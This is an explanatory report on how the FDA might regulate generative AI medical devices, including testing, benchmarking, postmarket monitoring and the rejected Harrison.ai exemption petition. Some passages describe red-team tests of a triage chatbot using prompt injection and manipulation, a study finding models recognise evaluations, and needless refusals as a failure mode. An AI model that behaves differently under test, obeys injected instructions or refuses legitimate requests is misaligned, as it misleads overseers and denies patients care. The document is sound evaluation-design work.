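If a patient's story contains 20 facts and there are five ways to phrase each, the patient can tell it in 5²⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA says the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for its traditional approach of testing a representative sample. Possible X-rays are just as numerous, yet a random sample of patients still gives a fair estimate of a device's accuracy. But unlike an X-ray machine, which produces only X-rays, someone using a chatbot can type anything, including requests its maker never intended it to handle.

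A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so the same message can lead to different advice. Suppose two chatbots each give correct advice to about 900 of 1,000 patients in an ordinary study.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| How it errs | Always wrong for the same 100 patients | Wrong 10% of the time for every patient |
| Correct in one run | 900 | About 900 |
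| Correct in all of ten runs | 900 | About 350 |

The maker of chatbot A should look for what the 100 patients have in common. Chatbot B is unreliable for everyone, and an ordinary study would not reveal the difference between the two chatbots.

Sensitivity and specificity also cover only part of the output. A tester can check whether the chatbot called for an ambulance, but its explanation is harder to score because it might include an invented fact or omit an important warning, and many explanations would be acceptable. The FDA suggests comparing such outputs with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The choice matters because a chatbot could match a typical general practitioner and still do much worse than a cardiologist.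 According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment or no care.

### The status of the FDA's discussion paper

These ideas come from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA published in August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the agency says on its page for the paper that it doesn't communicate even proposed expectations about evidence for future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The paper therefore sets no requirements that a maker could comply with or that a reviewer could cite to reject a product.

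Binding requirements could be years away. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency set policy through individual decisions.

### The risk grid

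The FDA's risk grid classifies a function by its independence and the harm a wrong output could do. The four levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, a device that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while one that advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, although both devices only provide information. A device that prescribes antibiotics without supervision for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke.

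The triage chatbot would rank high because it directs patients to act and a mistake could kill them. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't change that, since the FDA judges what the output leads people to do. The agency also counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would miss no heart attacks, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and lost trust among the harms.

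The FDA is considering whether functions used by patients are riskier, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating these functions as riskier by default. It argues that the risk depends on whether safeguards apply before the output influences a decision. That argument is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for an appointment, but nobody checks the triage chatbot's advice before the patient acts on it.

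A maker can't yet work out from the grid what to submit. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to device classes I, II and III.

### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA is considering a premarket evaluation in two parts. The first is benchmarking, which uses defined, reusable tests outside clinical care. Makers would test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and user interface, because a good score for the underlying model alone doesn't show how the product behaves. That model is usually a foundation model, a general-purpose system that developers adapt to particular tasks.

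Innolitics lists ten elements, from which makers would choose according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Keeping within scope | Giving in to adversarial prompts, prompt injection or emotional manipulation; gradual drift; refusing legitimate requests |
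| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses or unit conversions, accepting implausible values |
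| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that patients can't understand, pressure, encouraging too much trust |
| Generalisability | Stability | Changes across repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Worse results for some populations, dialects, accents or reading levels |
| Agentic devices only | Planning and acting | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

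Device makers would set their methods, scoring and acceptance criteria in advance. The people judging the answers would be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The second part, clinical confirmation, tests the device in real or realistic care. The FDA describes five forms of it and says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. The last column shows how each form would apply to the triage chatbot.

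| Form | What happens | Limits for the triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | A stored record can't answer a follow-up question |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its output doesn't affect treatment | Patients can't hold a conversation with a chatbot whose replies are hidden |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present cases to the device | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do |
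| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | They can't see what a patient would do next |
| Prospective study | Researchers enrol patients and follow what happens | Slow and costly, and may still miss rare harms |

The first two forms suit software that drafts a report from a scan better than they suit a chatbot. A chatbot could sensibly be tested first with actors playing patients, then with real patients, with a nurse reading each reply before the patient sees it.

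The FDA concedes that these studies may lack the statistical power of traditional effectiveness trials, and it asks how makers should choose sample sizes. Lenz identifies a gap at an earlier step, because acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements and the paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a product whose output varies.

### A sample test of scope

Neither of the two elements closest to robustness has a pass mark yet. The protocols and numbers here illustrate what a regulator could ask for.

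Suppose the triage chatbot's intended use excludes treatment with prescription drugs. Its maker first lists forbidden outcomes, such as recommending a dose of a prescription drug or telling someone with signs of a heart attack to stay home. The test then has four steps.

1. Independent testers write 300 attacks, 75 each of adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and gradual drift over a long conversation.
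2. They run each attack ten times in fresh conversations, on the version patients will use and with its real permissions.
3. They send 400 legitimate requests, including some that sound suspicious, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.
4. Clinicians check every conversation for forbidden outcomes and needless refusals.

The main metric is the share of attacks that produce a forbidden outcome in at least one of the ten runs. Each attack is run repeatedly because real attackers can also try more than once. If an attack works 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs would expose that attack only about 40% of the time, but if many of the 300 attacks had the same success rate, the test would almost certainly catch some of them.

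To pass, the chatbot must produce no forbidden outcome in any of the 300 attacks, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of forbidden outcomes at about 1%. To claim 1% for each kind of attack, the testers would need 300 attacks of each kind. Because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing everything, it must also refuse no more than 12 of the 400 legitimate requests, which keeps the upper bound on the rate of needless refusals below 5%.

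The 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for others. A maker that fails and fixes the problem should therefore face newly written attacks in the retest. The models in the prompt-injection experiments described earlier would have failed this test by a wide margin. Makers can improve their chances of passing by relying less on the model and more on ordinary software, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing a prescription dose.

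### How wording changes medical answers

In its account of the FDA's concerns, the Norwegian Directorate of Health says language models can respond differently to small changes in wording. Several experiments have measured how much the responses change.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, using changes such as typing errors, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4, became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. For the triage chatbot, this kind of error would matter most, because people who are ill, frightened or writing in a second language may type this way.

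In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues instead replaced the correct option in 68 exam-style questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that had only learned to recognise familiar answers would do badly on this test. But the new questions are also harder, because a model has to reject every other option, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

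Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Easily Distracted*, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues added distracting statements to medical questions, such as ones that used a clinical word in a non-clinical sense, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. The drug advertisements that influenced 12 models in the 2026 test described earlier are a commercial version of the same problem.

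Newer models have replaced GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, so nobody should use these figures to estimate the error rate of a device built today. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost much less accuracy than Llama did, and current models with stronger reasoning probably lose even less. But the experiments show that models that score well on the original questions can differ greatly in stability. Better models don't remove that problem, so a maker has to test the model it uses.

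### A sample test of stability

For the triage chatbot, clinicians could agree on the right advice for 600 cases, half of them emergencies. Testers would then present each case in 15 conversations.

| Version of the case | Conversations per case |
|---|---|
| Original wording, repeated | 5 |
| Paraphrases, some with typing errors or hesitant language | 5 |
| Same symptoms in a different order | 2 |
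| Irrelevant details added | 2 |
| Same facts spread over a long conversation | 1 |

The third through last versions take more work than they seem to, because a clinician has to confirm that each one keeps the medical meaning. Paraphrases need the same check, since changing "crushing pain" to "discomfort" could justify different advice.

The main metric is the share of emergencies for which the chatbot calls for an ambulance in all 15 conversations. An average would be too lenient, since a patient usually describes an emergency only once. Regulators could require the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 90%, which would allow the chatbot to fail about 20 of the 300 emergencies. The test also needs a limit on how many of the other 300 cases the chatbot sends to hospital.

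Testers should report how often the answer changes when a message is reworded without changing its meaning, and how often it changes when the same message is run twice. If two runs of the same message disagree in 6% of cases and two paraphrases disagree in 9%, rewording adds only about three percentage points. A maker can reduce disagreement between identical runs by making the model always choose the most likely token, but the chatbot may still respond differently to a paraphrase.

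Whether 90% is good enough is a clinical question. One way to answer it is to give telephone triage nurses the same reworded cases and measure how often their advice changes. That rate would put a number on the FDA's idea of a median clinician.

### Contaminated benchmarks and models that recognise tests

A foundation model's training data may include the questions used to test it. Suppose a model answers 80% of unfamiliar questions correctly, but its training data included 300 of the 1,000 questions in a public benchmark, and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 86% with no improvement in medical ability. Innolitics notes that the FDA names this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with saturation (nearly every model scores too high for the test to separate them) and questions that don't represent real use.

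The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets sealed, as they could with X-rays. Text test sets are harder to keep sealed because a chatbot that runs on a supplier's computers sends every test question to that supplier. The testers therefore need a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them. They should also add newly written cases each time they run the test and compare the scores on old and new cases.

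A model might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test conversations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, but it gives regulators less reason to assume that test results will carry over to patients.

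Exam questions are especially easy for a chatbot to recognise as a test because they are tidy and contain every relevant fact. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by using real patients' messages instead, with permission and without names. They can also compare how often the chatbot makes a particular error in the benchmark and in supervised use. A much higher rate with real patients would be a reason to distrust the benchmark, whether the chatbot recognised the test or the questions were unrealistic.

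### AI judges

The stability test produces 9,000 conversations, more than most makers can have clinicians read, so makers want a second language model to mark them. The FDA appears open to this, as long as the AI judge meets the same independence requirements as a human one. Innolitics, which builds such systems for clients, suggests having experts mark 1,000 reports and a model mark the rest. It has also proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the AI judge, with acceptance rates above 95% as the standard.

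If "acceptance" means agreement with clinicians, 95% is a poor standard when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge that approves everything agrees with the clinicians on 98% of answers and finds none of the harmful ones.

A regulator should ask instead for the judge's own sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, it will flag about 26 of the 1,000. The maker can then correct for the judge's mistakes:

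true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

If a judge catches 80% of harmful reports, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and flags 2.58% of reports overall, the true rate of harmful reports is (0.0258 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or 2%. But at that rate, 1,000 expert-marked reports would contain only 20 harmful ones, and a judge that caught 16 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The experts should therefore collect or write several hundred harmful answers to test the judge.

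It is hard to make an AI judge independent of the device it grades. Even if different companies built the two models, both may have learned the same outdated guideline from the same websites, and the judge would then approve the device's mistake. A second AI judge, which Innolitics also proposes, might share the error. Clinicians should therefore keep marking a random sample of answers, including some that every judge approved.

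### When the supplier changes the model

Many makers will build on a foundation model that another company owns and updates. In *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the FDA is considering a range of responses to these updates, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but a maker can hardly describe in advance a model that its supplier hasn't built.

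With permission, device makers could also cite master files, the voluntary and confidential files that the FDA has proposed for developers of foundation models. MedTech Dive compares this to how a gel capsule manufacturer can show the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses the capsules. According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for subgroups, safeguards and commitments about updates.

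Such a file could help a reviewer judge whether a benchmark was in the training data. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove its own product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Medical devices are a small part of their business, and a file listing failures could help competitors.

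A contract may protect patients better than a voluntary file. The maker can require its supplier to keep a fixed version available and announce changes in advance, then run the scope and stability tests on each new version before patients use it. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. That would limit the damage from a bad update, though patients could have used the changed model for up to a day. If a supplier won't guarantee a fixed version, a regulator has good reason to keep the model out of high-risk devices.

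### Examining AI as clinicians are examined

The FDA calls its approach competency-based and models it on how clinicians qualify. Medical students sit exams, practise under supervision and work within a defined scope, but they are not tested on every case they might meet. Many doctors are also reassessed periodically. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cites research proposing the same stages for generative AI, along with public reporting. That research includes a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in *JAMA* in 2026.

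The strongest argument for this model is that it doesn't depend on checking every input. A regulator can restrict a device to a few tasks, watch it closely at first, and widen its role as evidence accumulates. A common exam would also let reviewers compare products, which they can't do if every maker designs its own.

Lenz thinks the new vocabulary may add more confusion than clarity. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do.

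The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to claims of general "competency" points to the main weakness of the analogy. An exam can sample a small part of medicine because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can manage a complicated heart case will almost certainly understand a patient who misspells "chest". The experiments on wording suggest that this assumption is unsafe for language models. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights, but few people would have let it treat patients alone.

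A dangerous blind spot in a model can also harm more patients than one in a doctor, because every hospital that uses the model is exposed to it. Doctors can lose their licence or face a lawsuit, but it remains unclear who would be liable if a device that performs as well as an average clinician injured someone.

The later stages of the clinical model, supervised practice and a narrow scope, are therefore more useful to a regulator than the exam because they limit the harm from errors that no exam revealed. An exam score is useful mainly for rejecting weak products early.

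### Whether the FDA has already authorised a generative device

In September 2026 a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. Innolitics had argued otherwise in June in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), citing UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company describes UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

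The FDA's records describe UpDoc more narrowly. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies it as a drug dose calculator, and the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives its purpose as medication management. UpDoc received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025, 85 days after the FDA received the application. The decision summary shows that the clearance included a predetermined change control plan.

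UpDoc collects information through conversation, but a language model doesn't choose the dose. According to a copy of the FDA record published by Innolitics, deterministic algorithms, which always give the same result for the same data, work within limits set by a clinician. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* says that the conversational part records blood sugar, meals, symptoms and whether patients took their medicine, while a physician defines the dosing instructions.

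Both claims can therefore be right. If the company's description is accurate, the FDA has cleared a device that contains a generative model, but not one whose generated output decides treatment, which may be what the spokesperson meant. UpDoc's clearance is weak evidence that the agency knows how to evaluate open-ended medical advice, because clearing the device didn't require it to.

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to generative tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The designation gives promising devices faster access to reviewers but doesn't authorise them. These tools will be harder cases because the text they generate is itself the medical output.

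UpDoc's design also shows how a maker can simplify testing. If the conversation only collects data, a tester can mark each recorded value right or wrong. Suppose a patient says their blood sugar is "one eighty, sorry, one thirty". A system that records 180 could pass a wrong number to even a reliable dosing algorithm. If testers find no such error in 3,000 varied conversations, the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but 1,000 patients who each report one reading a day could still produce one wrong entry daily. A Bluetooth glucose monitor, which UpDoc supports, can avoid the problem by sending the number directly, so the language model only has to record what a sensor can't measure.

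## Whether monitoring after release can replace evidence before it

Testing before release delays products and still misses some errors, so some companies would rather release certain products without FDA review and monitor them closely in hospitals. Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads scans, asked the FDA in October 2025 to allow this for part of radiology. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 and explained in a letter where it thinks monitoring falls short.

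### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered software that detects suspicious areas on scans, helps diagnose them, or does both. It also covered triage software much like the hypothetical X-ray device. Together these make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

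A maker would have qualified by already holding a 510(k) clearance for a related product. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), a new triage product required an earlier triage clearance, but for the other types, a clearance for any one of them was enough. A company with a cleared program for finding lung nodules could therefore have released one for finding breast cancer without showing the FDA any results.

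In exchange, makers would have accepted new duties, which the American College of Radiology (2026) lists in its comments:

- a postmarket plan that includes performance monitoring;
- a way to export the AI's results;
- instructions for use inside the software itself;
- sales only to sites that train their staff, with users who can interpret the images without the device.

Existing special controls would have stayed in force, so makers would still have had to run the tests those controls require. But no reviewer would have checked the tests before the device was used in patient care.

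Congress allows such exemptions for class II devices if a 510(k) isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Among other things, the FDA considers whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. If the agency doesn't answer a petition within 180 days, it counts as granted by law, and the FDA answered this one less than three weeks before that deadline.

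The idea dates back at least to January 2021, when the first Trump administration, in its last days, proposed ending 510(k) reviews for a range of products that included AI software. The Biden administration withdrew the plan that April, saying it lacked adequate scientific support, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

### Who supported it and who didn't

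The FDA received 48 comments by the company's count, and most opposed the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes two companies in favour. Lunit argued that making experienced manufacturers repeat the process for every minor update or new type of lesion is costly and adds little safety. Quibim said the current system pushes manufacturers towards products that detect one finding, although radiologists look for many at once.

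Another company, RevealDx, wanted the FDA to reject the whole petition because nobody has established how well postmarket surveillance works for these products. RevealDx had won its own clearance that month, so it had a reason to want competitors to go through the same process. The Coalition for Health AI also opposed the petition, and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging called it "a dangerous gamble with patient lives".

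The two big radiology societies took different positions. The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption (RSNA, 2026). It pointed out that radiology AI can miss a finding or delay a diagnosis without visibly malfunctioning. Under the exemption, it said, physicians would have to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence".

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to refuse it. Its members feared that companies would seek an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption for harder products, and that so many devices would arrive at once that the FDA couldn't correct problems in time. They noted that nobody pays radiology practices to check or monitor AI. Since exempt devices would have no 510(k) summary, buyers would lose their main public source of information about them.

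The college therefore listed conditions in case the FDA granted the exemption. For example, clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays should not make software for three-dimensional chest CT scans eligible. Makers should sell exempt devices only to sites that send performance data to an independent national registry, and the FDA should audit makers' monitoring and be ready to cancel the exemption. The college runs such a registry, Assess-AI, so it would gain from the registry requirement. The requirement is still a good one, because a maker that alone holds the data on its product can be slow to recognize problems.

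### Why the FDA refused

The FDA mainly argued that one clearance is weak evidence about a manufacturer's next product. In Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency is quoted as saying that holding a 510(k) clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind even the cleared device, let alone those that future devices would need.

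The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one product code for this kind of software. In each case the reasons included deficiencies in performance testing or its results, and many of the makers had earlier authorisations for similar software. This is evidence against the idea that experienced makers can be left to judge their own tests. However, the FDA didn't choose this code at random, so the pattern may not hold for other products, and it doesn't show how many of the deficiencies would have harmed patients.

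The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when a device goes wrong. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. A patient's correct diagnosis may become known only after the device has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

The FDA objected that each maker would assess its own risk and choose a monitoring plan to match, while the agency would have no way to evaluate the plan. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) quotes the agency as calling this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". Harrison.ai had also argued that few adverse events involve these devices. The FDA replied that failures such as false positives don't get recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews may be one reason the numbers are low.

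The refusal came even though the administration had told the FDA to remove barriers for health AI, and the new head of the agency's digital health centre had previously worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

### The company's reply

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai accepted the decision but interpreted the figure on holds differently. It argued that if every submission runs into trouble, even those from makers with earlier clearances, the FDA's expectations may be the problem. The figure can't settle this because it doesn't show whether the holds led makers to fix their devices or only to rewrite their reports. The FDA hasn't published that information.

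The company says the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, whereas its own nine US clearances cover 13 uses. Delay does harm if such software works as well in American hospitals as its makers expect, and the purpose of a review is to test whether it does.

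Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to change the evidence it asks for instead of waiving review. It endorses proposals from the public comments to:

- accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies;
- accept more data from hospitals abroad;
- count time saved by radiologists as a clinical benefit.

The request about foreign data is the most promising, because a product already in use in Britain or Australia can produce thousands of real cases. American patients and scanners may still differ, so with such data a test could use fewer US hospitals but would still need some. Tests of the software alone would not show whether radiologists act sensibly on its output, though the American College of Radiology suggested that reader studies may matter less if only qualified readers use the device.

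### Inputs, outputs and confirmed diagnoses

Whether monitoring could have done what Harrison.ai hoped depends on what it measures. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, and 10 show a collapsed lung. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the hypothetical X-ray device correctly flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so staff see about 108 flags a month.

The easiest method is to track inputs, such as the make of scanner, the patients' ages or the average brightness of the images. Software can do this automatically on the day an image arrives. But inputs can change without performance getting worse. If the average age of 1,000 patients rises from 60 to 61.5, the change will probably be statistically significant, yet the device may read the older patients' X-rays just as well.

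Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. If doctors start treating very small collapses that they used to ignore, the right answer for some images changes, and the device misses patients it was never trained to flag.

Tracking outputs means watching the share of images the device flags, or the spread of its scores. This catches some failures quickly. If specificity drops from 90% to 85%, flags rise from 108 to about 158 a month, which is easy to notice. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, which is more dangerous, flags only fall from 108 to 107. That change is too small to detect because the monthly total varies by about 10 in either direction by chance. Outputs can also change without any fault in the device, for instance when a new trauma unit brings in more patients with a collapsed lung.

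Only the third method, comparing outputs with confirmed diagnoses, measures accuracy directly, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. A hospital can compare the device's flags with radiologists' final reports, so an export function like the one in the petition is useful. Those reports are an imperfect standard, though, because seeing the flag may influence the radiologist.

This method becomes much harder if no radiologist reads the images. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss software that would report normal X-rays on its own, which UK law currently prohibits. They note that the usual audits of disagreements between readers would disappear, and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software labels normal.

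The selection would have to be large. If the X-ray device worked alone in this way with 90% sensitivity, about 1 in 890 unflagged images would show a collapsed lung. With 80% sensitivity, it would be about 1 in 450. To tell these rates apart reliably, the hospital would need roughly 7,200 second readings, which would mean rereading every unflagged image for eight months, or a tenth of them for almost seven years.

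### How long it takes to notice a fall

When radiologists do read every image, the number of confirmed cases sets the pace. The usual formula for the number needed is

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²,

where p₀ is the promised sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of an alarm when sensitivity really has fallen to p₁ (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 80%, this comes to ((0.494 + 0.336) ÷ 0.1)², or about 69 confirmed collapsed lungs.

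| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital with 10 cases a month | Ten such hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | About 250 | 25 months | 2.5 months |
| 80% | 69 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 70% | 20 | 2 months | 6 days |

During the seven months, the single hospital would miss about 14 collapsed lungs instead of 7, and it would still have a one in five chance of not detecting the problem. It can't simply make the test more sensitive, because that would cause more false alarms. If 1,000 hospitals each ran the current test once on a sound device, about 50 would report a problem that didn't exist. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the number of cases needed to about 107, which would take nearly 11 months to collect.

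Pooling data reduces the number of missed patients as well as the time needed. If ten hospitals each monitor alone, each has about seven extra misses before it reaches the 69 cases it needs, or about 70 extra misses in all. If they share data, they have only about seven in total before they reach 69 cases.

Pooling results works only if sensitivity falls at all ten hospitals. If one hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's sensitivity there drops to 80%, while the other nine stay at 90%, the pooled figure falls only to 89%. Detecting that drop would take about 5,700 cases, or almost five years. A registry should therefore also compare results by scanner model, software version and type of patient, so that hospitals with the same problem are in the same group.

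The calculation also shows that monitoring is a poor substitute for testing before release when the problem already exists. If the device was at 80% from the start and its maker's flawed test missed this, 69 stored X-rays from other hospitals would have given the same chance of finding out before any patient relied on it. Monitoring is worthwhile for changes that happen after release, because no earlier test could have measured them.

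### Monitoring in practice

Existing systems fall short of this ideal. The FDA itself has recognised that its mechanisms for market surveillance are "inadequate", according to a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. STAT's story on the petition, *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), cites that report and quotes Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania, who called the monitoring of AI, at the FDA and in hospitals, "woefully insufficient".

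There is little field evidence on how quickly monitoring catches a failing device. Weekly checks of the Epic sepsis model at Mass General Brigham in 2024 show that a large hospital group can track accuracy closely, but they found no decline, so they don't show how fast the group would have caught one. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues on how hard it is to detect when performance starts to shift. That study tested three methods of detecting changed inputs, partly on chest X-rays from when COVID-19 appeared. It found that accuracy was a poor guide to whether the data had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images.

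Hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, an older technology that marks suspicious spots by fixed rules, before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. After the software had become part of routine care, a large analysis, which the National Center for Health Research cites, found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection in digital screening, and some radiologists detected fewer cancers with the software than without it.

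To find better monitoring methods, the FDA asked in its September 2025 *Request For Public Comment* how hospitals and companies measure AI performance in real use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they balance automated checks with human reviewers. The agency was especially interested in methods already used at scale.

More than 100 responses arrived, and in many of them device makers and hospitals disagreed over who should do the monitoring. Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, asked that patients be told when a model used in their care changes, MedTech Dive reported.

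Some proposals were more specific. The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA's adverse-event forms to record unstable algorithms and mismatches between the training data and the patients a hospital serves. The American Medical Informatics Association, a society of health data specialists, proposed in AMIA (2025) that makers of models that update should define triggers for retesting or correction in advance, as in drug safety monitoring, and that institutions should pool their results. Neither group suggested how large a fall in performance should set off a trigger or how many cases a hospital should collect before it trusts the result, although a monitoring plan's ability to detect problems depends on both numbers.

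### What a change control plan adds

When the FDA refused the petition, it pointed makers to predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which it thought could achieve many of the petition's aims. A PCCP lets a maker carry out listed updates without a new submission. In it, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how it will control the risks. The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

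The maker of the X-ray device might plan to retrain its model on images from new portable machines. In the plan, it could commit to releasing the new version only if, on X-rays the model has never seen, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 85% and specificity does not fall. If monitoring later shows that performance has dropped on one of those machines, the maker can fix the device in weeks instead of waiting months for another 510(k) clearance.

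A PCCP therefore shortens the time between finding a problem and fixing it, but someone still has to find the problem. It also keeps the FDA's review before release, which is its main difference from the petition. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that not every change can go into a plan. Adding pneumonia detection to the X-ray device would give it a new intended use, so it would normally need a new submission. Harrison.ai fairly objects that PCCPs, as the FDA runs them, don't solve its problem, because it wants to add dozens of findings.

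RSNA would make PCCPs mandatory. It would also have both hospitals and makers report performance deviations directly to the FDA, and let them request changes to a plan. Hospitals would keep long-term access to old versions of the software so they could check whether an update had caused a problem. The special controls in the Federal Register already require part of this for radiology measurement software with a PCCP, whose label must explain how users will learn about each change.

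### Staged release, shadow deployment and expiring clearances

Regulators can require a staged release, a middle option between demanding full evidence before release and demanding none. The maker starts at a few hospitals and expands only if the results hold up. The main benefit is that fewer patients are exposed to a failure before anyone responds to it. Suppose the X-ray device's true sensitivity is 80%, and it takes two months after the warning signs appear to confirm the diagnoses and withdraw the product. If 200 hospitals with ten cases a month each use the device, it will miss about 400 extra collapsed lungs in those two months, compared with about ten if only five hospitals use it.

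Shadow deployment avoids even those ten, because clinicians don't see the output. Five hospitals would collect 69 cases in about six weeks, which is a short wait to test an image-reading device on current patients and scanners. The study needs a rule for what happens when the software flags something a radiologist missed, since ignoring the flag would be hard to defend. It also can't show whether radiologists use the device well, so a staged release is a sensible next step.

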